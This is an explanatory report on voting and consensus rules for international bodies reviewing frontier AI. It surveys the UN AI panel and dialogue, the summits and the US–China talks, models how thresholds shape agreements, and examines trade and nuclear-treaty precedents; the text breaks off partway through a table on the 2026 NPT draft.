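# Decision Rules and Outcome Documents for International Review Bodies on Frontier AI

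## What is an international review body, and which ones does frontier AI have?

An international review body is a group of states, or of experts appointed by states, that meets at set intervals to assess a risk or an agreement and say what should happen next. Governments have long had such bodies for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. Since 2023 they have begun to set up forums for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The founders of a review body have to decide what it publishes and how much agreement its members need before it can act, which is its decision rule. An outcome document is the text that a meeting issues as its result, whether delegations negotiated it line by line or a chair wrote it alone.

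### Three tasks that go under the name of review

Assessing facts means establishing what frontier AI systems can do, what harm they have caused and how certain both findings are. Judging compliance means comparing what a state did with what it promised. Deciding what changes means adding or dropping a duty, moving a threshold or opening talks on a new agreement.

Older institutions tend to keep these tasks apart. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) only assesses facts. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency judges compliance. It can find that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement and report that state to the UN Security Council. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, decide on changes, such as tightening the schedules for phasing out those chemicals.

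Proposals for AI institutions also differ by task. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, groups 49 proposals under seven models. Its "scientific consensus-building" model corresponds to assessing facts, and its model of enforcing standards or restrictions includes judging compliance. Its models of political consensus-building and policy coordination both belong to deciding what changes. The other three models (emergency response, joint research, and sharing benefits or access) are not forms of review. The literature review lists as an open question whether such institutions should decide by consensus or simple majority.

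The separation matters because a decision rule that suits one task can fail at another. If a body judges compliance by consensus, the accused state has to consent to the finding against it. Fact-finding on AI has a different problem, limited access to data, which no decision rule can fix. *International AI Institutions* recounts Bak-Coleman and colleagues' point that climate scientists work with rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while researchers on digital technologies often cannot get the data they need.

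### The decision rules

Under consensus, a text passes without a vote if no participant formally objects. A delegation that dislikes the text can stay silent, or accept it and put its reservations on record. The UN General Assembly created the two UN bodies on AI this way on 26 August 2025, through resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly's record of the decision reads "Adopted without vote", and Spain's foreign ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), said the resolution was adopted "by consensus".

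Unanimity is stricter because every member has to agree explicitly. NATO admits new members only by unanimous agreement. Sweden applied in May 2022 and joined in March 2024, after the last two allies, Turkey and Hungary, ratified its entry.

A simple majority is more than half of the votes. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly decides ordinary questions by a simple majority of members present and voting. A qualified majority is a larger share, most often two thirds, which the same article requires for "important questions" such as the budget or the admission of a new member. A concurrent majority requires a majority in each of two or more groups of states as well as overall. For example, when parties to the Montreal Protocol vote on a tighter phase-out schedule, two thirds of those voting must agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the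 rest.

Suppose a body has 100 member states, of which 60 favour a proposal, 25 oppose it and 15 abstain. Under UN practice, members who abstain do not count as voting, so there are 85 votes. A simple majority is 43 and two thirds is 57, so the proposal passes under either rule. If the rule were two thirds of all members, the proposal would need 67 votes and would fail. It would also fail under unanimity, and under consensus if any of the 25 formally objected.

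Now suppose that 30 of the 100 states have a frontier AI industry or supply one, and that only 5 of those 30 vote yes while 20 vote no. The proposal still has its 60 votes, 55 of them from the other states, but it fails under a concurrent majority because most of the industrial group voted against it. Much of the argument over decision rules is about whether this is a sensible safeguard or a veto for the states under review.

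### Review conferences and standing bodies

A review conference brings together all the parties to a treaty, usually every five years, to assess how the treaty is working. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, has had them at about that interval since 1975. A standing body is a permanent organ that can make decisions between reviews. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has two. Its conference of all member states meets every year, and its Executive Council of 41 states meets several times a year.

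When a meeting ends without agreement, delegates to a standing body can put the same item on the agenda a few months later, but parties to a review conference may have no occasion to try again for years. Until then they are left with the fallback, which is whatever rule or situation continues to apply when a body agrees on nothing. For a weapons treaty, the fallback is usually the treaty itself, with all its duties intact, but frontier AI has no comparable treaty.

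### The forums that exist for AI

Six international forums deal with frontier AI regularly enough to compare with a review body.

| Forum | Who takes part | How often it meets | What it may decide | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states and observers; accredited companies, NGOs and academics | Yearly, for up to two days, in Geneva and New York by turns | Nothing that commits a state | A summary by the two co-chairs |
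| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Reports yearly; updates the General Assembly up to twice a year | The content of its own report | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs |
| AI summit series | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Irregularly: Bletchley Park 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | The wording of a declaration that each state may sign or decline | Voluntary declarations; pledges by companies |
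| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers whom some 30 governments and several international organisations nominate | Full reports in 2025 and 2026, with shorter updates between them | The content of its own report | A scientific report without policy recommendations |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | No fixed calendar; first meeting in November 2024 | Its own programme of technical work | Joint tests of models and shared methods |
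| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | First round in September 2026, next set for November 2026 | Whatever both governments accept | Each government's own account |

### The two UN bodies

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325 is the closest thing frontier AI has to a founding charter for a worldwide review. It limits the two bodies it created to the non-military domain, so their remit covers an AI system that runs a power grid but not the same system in a military targeting centre.

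The Scientific Panel's job is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The phrase closely follows the IPCC's motto and limits the Panel to assessing facts. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may be UN staff. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In a notice of 15 June, the UN (2026) said there had been more than 2,600 candidates and named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

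The Global Dialogue is where governments hear the report. The UN General Assembly described it as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share best practices. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of its seven subjects, alongside capacity gaps, human rights, open-source software and others, so the risks of frontier systems take up part of a two-day annual meeting. Attendees must represent a government, an organisation or another stakeholder group rather than come in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil-society project CADE.

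The resolution contains no voting rule for the Dialogue, which has little need for one at present because the co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary themselves. The need grows slightly in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second session, due in New York in May, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Any common understandings then feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN text from which both bodies come. The Assembly did not specify what happens if governments cannot agree on any. During that review, at the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. It adopted those terms by consensus, but the Charter allows it to decide the bodies' future by a vote.

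Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue fully meets the definition of a review body. The Panel assesses the risk but may not recommend a response, while delegates to the Dialogue may discuss a response but cannot decide on one. Neither body has been given the task of judging compliance.

### The summits, the Safety Report and the institutes

The other three multilateral forums grew out of the summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each summit's host chooses the guests and the theme, so the series has no permanent membership, secretariat or rules of procedure. Governments can decline to sign a summit's declaration, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio now leads both this report and the UN Panel, whose subjects overlap. The Safety Report is narrower and closer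 to frontier AI, because it covers the risks of general-purpose systems but not the UN Panel's wider social agenda.

The safety institutes are government offices that test advanced models. Their network is a working group of technical staff, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It comes closest to producing its own evidence, while the two scientific reports synthesise what others have published. China was not a founding member, so one of the two leading AI powers is outside the forum with the most direct technical knowledge.

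### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China discuss AI in their trade negotiations. On 24 September, Global Times, in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), quoted a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that the first round took place at the latest session of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries' leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits.

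The two governments' accounts are close on substance but differ on the name. The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI", according to The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "China-US AI Dialogue". When asked about the wording, it said it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint, in *US-China AI hotline?*, read as neither confirming nor denying the American version. The disagreement over the name does little harm, but a similar one over what counts as an incident would make the channel of little use in an emergency.

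That definition is still open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November round would take up what counts as a major risk, which events each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. Bessent instead said he hoped to compare ways to test advanced models before release.

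It is unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The two presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, but that meeting was not a round of the dialogue. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the round for "the 27th", evidently of November, but no second outlet corroborates the date. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the round as set for that month, so it had apparently not yet happened.

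The Shenzhen meeting produced two announcements on AI, neither backed by a written text. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no further details of their content, timing or application (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the UN bodies' remit, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

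### Which of them can bind a state

None of the six forums can bind a state on frontier AI. The two expert reports carry no recommendations, the summit declarations are voluntary, and the safety institutes have no authority over governments. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind member states, so even a unanimous outcome from the Dialogue would have no legal force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is not in the table, comes closest to an exception. This treaty creates duties for the states that ratify it, but it was not written specifically for frontier systems.

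The United States and China could bind each other by treaty. With only two members, every decision rule requires both to agree, because a majority of two is two. A treaty therefore depends only on whether both are willing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump rejected global AI regulation.

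## How does a decision rule shape what a body can agree?

The more members a rule requires to agree, the harder it is for a body to decide anything, and the safer each member is from decisions it dislikes. Economists first worked out this trade-off for citizens living under one government. Unlike those citizens, states can leave the body, and they often have a tolerable situation to fall back on if talks fail.

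### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

The standard account comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which questions will come up. The person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are losses from other people's decisions, such as a tax that a majority passes over the person's objection. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains the group fails to make.

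Both costs depend on K, the number of members in a group of N whose consent the rule requires. External costs, C(K), fall as K rises and reach zero at K = N, since nobody consents to a loss they can prevent. Decision costs, D(K), which come from bargaining, rise with K. The best rule is the value of K that minimizes C(K) + D(K). At that point, requiring one more member's consent would raise decision costs by about as much as it lowered external costs. If decision costs were zero, the best rule would always be unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock conclude in *The Rule of Unanimity*.

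Decision costs climb most steeply near unanimity. Under a low threshold, members can seek another partner if one demands too much. No member is replaceable when everyone must agree, so each has a reason to hold out for a larger share. *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of a town where objections from 20% of neighbouring owners can stop a change in land use. An applicant needs the consent of 80% of the owners, which is far easier to get than the consent of all of them because the applicant can leave out the most stubborn. Even a threshold slightly below unanimity therefore removes much of the reward for holding out.

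Buchanan and Tullock argued that requiring a simple majority is not much better than requiring 49% unless one of the two costs changes abruptly at the halfway point. They also thought that no group should use one rule for everything. People will want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights, and a lower threshold for ordinary business. An AI review body could likewise set a higher threshold for imposing a duty to halt a training run than for requesting information.

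Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, two American law professors, applied this approach to international organisations and called the cost of being outvoted "exploitation costs". Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review that its author calls rough, summarises their predictions, including that similar states will accept lower voting thresholds. This makes sense because a state loses less when the states that outvote it want much the same things. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), Posner and Sykes judged all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They attributed this more to the difficulty of combining efficient decisions with protection for members than to great powers. They proposed quadratic voting, in which a member can show how strongly it cares about a question by buying extra votes,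 at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. They conceded that the idea may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people choosing a decision rule cannot predict whether they will usually win or lose under it, and they warned that their analysis fails where permanent coalitions are predictable. The states designing an AI review body can make that prediction, because the United States and China know that they host the leading developers and most other states know that they do not. Each state can therefore judge a threshold by how it would affect its own interests. Lockwood Payton (2010) argues that states which expect to be in the voting minority push for consensus, so a government's preference for consensus may reflect its position more than any general view of how to decide well.

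### Matching the rule to the problem

The voting threshold is one part of an institution's design. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), listed four others: who belongs, which issues the institution covers, how far it centralises tasks, and how easily its members can adapt its rules. They argued that states choose these features to suit the problems they face, including dividing costs and benefits, preventing cheating, managing large or unequal memberships, and coping with uncertainty.

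Two examples show the difference between a dispute over shares and uncertainty. When Canada and the United States divide a salmon catch, they know how many fish there are but disagree about who gets them. Japan and the United States, which develop missile defences together, have agreed to share the results but do not know whether the research will work. Frontier AI involves both problems, because governments do not know what the next systems will be able to do and disagree about who should bear the cost of limits. Delegates can settle the disagreement over costs by a vote, but they cannot learn what a model can do that way.

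Koremenos and colleagues also require an institution's rules to be "incentive compatible", meaning that members gain enough over the long run to follow them. A rule that relies on members to punish violators works only if those members have a reason to do so. A majority can vote for sanctions on AI developers, but the decision may have little effect if the states that would have to apply the sanctions voted no.

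### Why agreement gets harder with numbers

If each state accepts a text with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of states. That is about 0.98 for 2 states, 0.86 for 15, 0.28 for 128 and 0.15 for 191, the number of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For an even chance of unanimous agreement among 191 states, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.996. Under a two-thirds rule, the text would almost certainly pass even if each state's probability of accepting fell to 0.8.

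In practice, states consult allies and follow regional groups instead of deciding independently, so agreement is more likely than the simple calculation suggests. If the 191 states acted as ten blocs, each with a 0.99 chance of accepting, the chance of agreement would be about 0.90. States also differ in how likely they are to accept. If one government has only a 0.1 chance of accepting, the chance of consensus cannot exceed 0.1. The size of the membership alone cannot explain why three Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews in a row have ended without a final document.

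Negotiation also changes the odds of adoption. Drafters can improve them by anticipating an objection and rewriting the text to meet it, but a delegation that knows its consent is indispensable has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance and ask for more. *The Costs of Decision-Making* adds that each member of a larger group bears less of the responsibility for failure and so is slower to make concessions. Bodies that work by consensus can still produce texts, but the effort to win over the last few delegations affects what those texts contain.

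### Five states and one text

In a hypothetical negotiation, five states want restrictions on frontier AI of strength 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9. If they agree on nothing, the fallback is 0, meaning no restrictions. Each state accepts any text that is at least as close to its preferred strength as the fallback is. The state that wants 4, for instance, accepts anything up to 8, because 8 and 0 are equally far from 4. The strongest texts the five states will accept are therefore 2, 8, 12, 16 and 18, respectively.

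Now let the state that wants 9 propose a text that the others can only take or leave.

| Rule | States whose consent the proposer needs | Text it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All five | 2 |
| Four of five | Those that want 4, 6, 8 and 9 | 8 |
| Simple majority | Those that want 6, 8 and 9 | 9 |

Under unanimity, the least willing state sets the limit. Allowing agreement without one state quadruples the strength of the text, while moving from there to a simple majority raises it by only 1. These gains depend on how far apart the states are. If the least willing state wanted a strength of 3 instead of 1, unanimity would produce a text with a strength of 6.

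The result also depends on who drafts the text. If the state that wants 1 drafted it, that state would propose 1, and all five would accept it under any of the three rules. If delegates could amend the text freely and decide by simple majority, they would settle on 6, since three of the five prefer 6 to anything stronger and three prefer it to anything weaker. A founder who worries about majority domination should therefore care who drafts the text as well as how many votes it needs.

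Under unanimity, adding members can weaken the text a body agrees on. If a sixth state that wanted only 0.5 joined, the strongest text everyone would accept would fall from 2 to 1. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* explores this possibility in world trade, where members have decided by consensus while their number has grown.

### How the fallback changes the bargain

Consensus makes an existing duty hard to remove as well as hard to strengthen. Suppose an earlier treaty already imposes restrictions of strength 3, which stay in force if the five states fail to agree. The state that wants 1 now refuses anything stronger than 3, and the others refuse anything weaker. Under unanimity the restrictions stay at 3, though the same states would have agreed on only 2 if they had started with nothing.

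*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that consensus inherently favours the status quo. Whether this is good depends on what the status quo contains. Without a dedicated treaty on frontier AI to fall back on, consensus would protect much less in that field than it does in arms control.

A stronger fallback can lead to a weaker agreement. With the existing restrictions at 3, the state that wants 4 is almost satisfied and accepts nothing above 5. If four of five states must agree, the proposer can now get at most 5, compared with 8 when the fallback was 0. A state that is content to see the talks fail can hold out for more, whichever voting rule applies.

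### When a state can stay out or leave

*The Costs of Decision-Making* assumes for simplicity that members must remain in the group. But states can usually decline to join a treaty, and many treaties let them leave, which gives them an exit option. Suppose the state that wants 1 is home to a leading AI developer. The other four adopt a text of 8, and that state stays out because it prefers no restrictions to restrictions that strong.

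A rough way to value the text is to multiply its strength by the share of frontier AI it covers. A text of strength 2 that covers all frontier AI is worth 2. If the absent state hosts half of all frontier AI, a text of strength 8 that covers the other half is worth 4.

| Absent state's share of frontier AI | Value of 2, with everyone inside | Value of 8, with that state outside |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 6 |
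| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.8 |

On this measure, the stronger text is better unless the absent state hosts more than three quarters of frontier AI. However, the measure overstates the stronger text's value if other states leave too. Suppose the absent state hosts 50% of frontier AI and the state that wants 4 hosts another 30%. If the second state also withdraws because it will not accept limits that its main rival has escaped, the text covers only 20% of frontier AI and is worth 1.6. Companies could also move their most advanced work to the absent state.

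The type of risk matters even more. If harm grows with the total amount of unrestricted AI, a text that covers most of it is useful. If a single unrestricted system could cause a catastrophe, the protection is only as good as the weakest restriction on any leading developer. In that case, the text of 8 would be worth nothing if one such developer stayed out, while the text of 2 would be worth 2. A strong text that leaves out a leading developer is therefore easier to defend for risks that accumulate than for risks that one laboratory could create alone.

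Even in a body that votes, an indispensable state can get much of the power of a veto by threatening to stay out. Voting removes the veto from states whose participation matters less. If the state that wants 1 had no AI industry, it could still hold the text at 2 under unanimity, but under voting the others could go ahead without it and lose almost no coverage.

Exit rights can also make majority rule acceptable to weaker states. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that use majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. This fits the idea that states want a way out when others can outvote them. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an exit clause can also help a weak state that stays,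 because it makes the state's threat to leave more credible and so strengthens its bargaining position.

Founders can instead give a veto to the members they most need to keep. Caro-Burnett (2022), in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, modelled a body that cannot force its members to cooperate and found that granting some of them a permanent veto can be rational. Established institutions also face questions about members leaving. Howse (2026) considers both expelling the United States from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a voluntary American withdrawal as possible responses to the Trump administration's tariffs.

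### How power works behind consensus

Consensus gives every delegation the same right to object, but some can keep objecting for longer. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the American trade law scholar Richard Steinberg, examines consensus bargaining in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade regime that began in 1947, and in its successor, the WTO. Steinberg found that members launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining, which produces roughly balanced outcomes that leave everyone better off. They closed the rounds through power-based bargaining, in which strong states used leverage from outside the rules. Members created binding law when they closed a round, so power had the most influence on the final terms. Steinberg called the practice "organized hypocrisy" because it let members formally honour the equality of states while strong states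 dominated the results.

The closing of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, shows the method. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, recounts that in 1991 the United States and the European Communities (EC) agreed on a plan they called "the power play". They would leave the 1947 agreement and sign a nearly identical one. Leaving would end their promises to give every member their best tariff terms. They would renew those promises only for countries that accepted all the new WTO agreements, including several that most developing countries had previously refused.

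The voting rule stayed the same, but refusing the agreements became worse for the developing countries. Previously, they could refuse and keep trading on the old terms. Now they would lose guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets, which gave them a reason to accept even if they had not changed their minds about the agreements. A state that controls advanced chips or access to the best models could try to put similar pressure on a consensus body for AI.

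Such leverage can weaken. According to Steinberg, developing countries later held together by bundling their demands, so that rivals could not easily win one of them over with a concession on a single issue. They became effective blockers in the Doha Round, the next set of global trade talks. The United States and the EC also signed many separate trade deals that guaranteed partners access to US and EC markets. Because these partners no longer depended on the WTO for that access, the two powers could not repeat the manoeuvre.

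### The case for consensus

Consensus makes it easier to bring in states that fear being outvoted, and a body for frontier AI needs the states that host the developers. Forethought reports that, in a dataset of about 300 organisations, unanimity is more common among security bodies, where a bad decision could seriously harm a member. It also suggests that the United States may have stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, because the other members refused weighted voting. One counterargument is that exit clauses and weighted votes can also reassure a reluctant state, without giving every other member a veto.

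Defenders also expect better compliance, since a government that has accepted a text has less reason to evade it. This argument is strong when governments must carry out the decision themselves. But high compliance is weak evidence of success if members agreed only to what they already intended to do. In the five-state example, a text set at 2 requires less of four states than they already wanted to do.

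A consensus rule can also fail when one member accuses another. Under the old GATT system, a country accused of breaking trade rules could block the creation of a panel to hear the case, the adoption of the panel's ruling, or permission for the other side to retaliate. Steinberg writes that the United States, frustrated by this, turned to a domestic law that let it threaten trade sanctions on its own judgement. The consensus rule had protected the accused country from a collective ruling but left it to face a stronger state alone.

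The legitimacy argument for consensus is that a text all states accept carries more authority than one some of them opposed. Consensus also respects states' formal equality, which matters to small states with little other influence. Steinberg's evidence weakens this argument, because silence in a consensus meeting may reflect pressure more than agreement. Forethought summarises a survey in which people who work at international organisations associated consensus rules with poorer problem-solving. The same summary links greater perceived legitimacy to deliberation and to access for non-state participants. These are insiders' opinions, so they do not show that consensus bodies solve fewer problems.

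The most principled argument for consensus is that it protects minorities. Most states have no frontier AI industry, and they could vote for restrictions that fall almost entirely on a few others. Buchanan and Tullock's theory supports strong safeguards against such decisions, but it also includes the harm people do when no collective decision restrains them. In their example, a factory's smoke soils the neighbours' laundry. A unanimity rule would protect the factory owner from being outvoted, but it would also let the owner block any limit on the smoke. If frontier AI endangers people outside the country that develops it, a veto protects that country as a minority, but it also lets its government block limits that would protect everyone exposed to the risk.

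### The case for voting

A vote lets a body finish its work when the last few objections cannot be resolved, which is useful for a technology that can change a great deal between annual meetings. Voting helps most with decisions the body can carry out itself, such as commissioning a study, publishing a finding or calling an extra session. It helps less with a new duty on states, such as a limit on training, because governments still have to ratify it and put it into effect, and the states that matter can take years to accept it.

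Voting also prevents one state from blocking all the others, but only if members are willing to vote. Lockwood Payton points out that the WTO has a formal majority rule that its members rarely use. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have been readier to vote, and did so in 2018 and 2021 over the objections of Syria and Russia. Defenders of consensus can reply that a fixed majority, like Buchanan and Tullock's permanent coalitions, may outvote the same minority repeatedly, which would give the losing states good reason to leave. A higher threshold or a separate majority among the affected states reduces that danger but also makes blocking easier.

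A recorded vote shows which governments opposed a text, so voters, allies and companies can press those governments for an explanation. Under consensus, several governments that object can stay silent while one takes the blame, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was alone. But a recorded vote can also harden positions, since a government that has publicly voted no may find it awkward to join later.

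## Why have three nuclear treaty reviews in a row ended without a final document?

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it by consensus, and each of their last three conferences broke down over a single regional dispute. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected wording about Ukrainian nuclear sites under its control. In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. The parties negotiate the final document as one package, so each dispute also blocked the rest of the text.

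Five of the parties are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article VI obliges them to pursue disarmament. The other parties have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At a review, the two groups judge each other's performance, and any member of either group can block the final document.

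### How a review conference works

In each five-year cycle, a preparatory committee open to all parties meets three times before the conference to settle the agenda and, if it can, recommend what the conference should agree. All three sessions before the 2026 conference ended without agreed recommendations (Hund, 2026, *Dokumentation der 11. Überprüfungskonferenz zum Vertrag über die Nichtverbreitung von Atomwaffen*). The chair of the 2024 session instead issued a personal account, *Chair's summary* (United Nations, 2024), and warned that it was "not agreed language".

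The conference itself takes four weeks. It usually meets at UN headquarters, but the parties pay for it and set its rules (European Leadership Network, *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference*, 2021). Ministers and ambassadors first give speeches for three to five days, according to a guide from the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023). Delegates then divide into three main committees, on disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The conference president, a diplomat from one of the parties, turns the committees' work into a single draft and decides whether to submit it for adoption.

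Delegates treat the draft as a package so that they can trade concessions across subjects. A government that cares more about disarmament than reactor safety can give way on safety in return for something on disarmament from a government with the opposite priorities. Elbahtimy (2026), a nuclear policy researcher who followed the 2026 conference, cites the negotiators' maxim that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" in *The Clock Ticks Down*. But this approach also allows a government with one objection to withhold its consent from every paragraph.

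### Why the parties do not vote

*NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, says consensus effectively gives each state a veto at these conferences. The written rules, however, allow a vote. Under Rule 28 of the rules of procedure that review conferences have customarily adopted, delegates must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus on a matter of substance. If it still comes to a vote, the president must wait 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. The text then passes if two thirds of the states present and voting support it and those supporters are also a majority of all participating states.

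The credentials committee accepted 131 states at the 2026 conference. If all of them had voted, a text would have needed 88 votes to pass. Abstentions could have lowered that number, but not below 66. No review conference has adopted a final document by vote.

The majority has probably not forced a final document through by vote mainly because the states likely to lose are the ones whose conduct it most wants to change. By 2026, 99 states had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban that negotiators at the UN adopted in 2017 with 122 votes. Rauf (2026), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, notes in the report *The Bomb Wins Again* that none of the five nuclear-weapon states has even sent observers to that treaty's meetings. The majority has already used a vote to get the text it wanted, and the states with the weapons stayed out. A final document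 that they had voted against would probably have just as little effect on their arsenals.

Timing also makes it hard to hold a vote. In 2026 delegates received the last draft on the night before the closing day, so a 48-hour wait before a vote would have run past the end of the conference. To keep a vote possible, a president would have to finish the text by the middle of the final week, and would lose the deadline pressure that usually brings the last concessions.

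### The disputes of 2015 and 2022

In 1995 the parties adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Israel, the only state in the region outside the NPT, has not opened its nuclear facilities to the full IAEA inspection the resolution envisaged. The 2015 review failed when the United States rejected a proposal to hold talks on such a zone, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

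In 2018 the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide, took up the proposal and set up a series of conferences on the zone, which had held six sessions by the end of 2025. Moving the subject to a body that can vote got the talks started. They were mainly about Israel's weapons, but Rauf reports that Israel has declined to take part.

In 2022 the dispute was over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied. Ukraine and many other delegations wanted the conference to hold Russia responsible for the danger there. According to Project Ploughshares' *Death by a Thousand Red Lines*, the drafters left out any direct reference to Russia's responsibility because everyone expected Russia to refuse it. Russia still objected to text about its control over Ukrainian nuclear facilities (UN News, *UN chief disappointed nuclear treaty conference ends without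 consensus*, 2022). The conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, indicated that only one nation had objected (Kobayashi, *After isolated Russia upends consensus, NPT Review Conference ends in failure*, 2022).

This is the clearest case for using Rule 28. Only one party openly opposed the draft, so it would almost certainly have won a two-thirds majority, and the parties would have kept 102 forward-looking paragraphs on many other subjects. But support for the draft was weaker than the single objection suggests. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* says that many states were unhappy with it but chose not to oppose consensus. Some of them might have abstained or voted no in a vote.

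### How the 2026 draft shrank

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the 2026 review conference and tried to leave more time for bargaining by circulating a draft on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022, delegates did not receive a comparable draft until the final week. Viet's draft was 13 pages long and had 91 operative paragraphs, the numbered paragraphs after the preamble that contain the commitments.

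Viet wanted the main committees to negotiate from this text, but delegations mostly rewrote their national positions as amendments. His first revision, on 13 May, grew to 14 pages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Two days later all three committees finished with procedural reports and left the substance to him. He issued a second revision on 17 May and asked the whole conference to comment on it in order. After two full sessions, delegates had not finished the preamble.

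Viet then moved the talks into closed meetings. His third revision, circulated on the night of 20 May, cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45. At a plenary meeting the next day, he asked delegates to stop trying to improve each paragraph and consider whether they could accept the document as a whole (United Nations, 2026). The fourth revision, issued that night, was eight pages long.

UN documents show an initial draft and four numbered revisions, five texts in all. Viet spoke of "four versions", presumably counting only the revisions. Elbahtimy and Rauf call the last text CRP.4, but Viet identified it in the plenary as CRP.2/Rev.4.

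The cuts removed passages that one or more powerful states disliked.

| Passage in an earlier draft | Result in the last draft | Whom the change suited |
|---|---|---|
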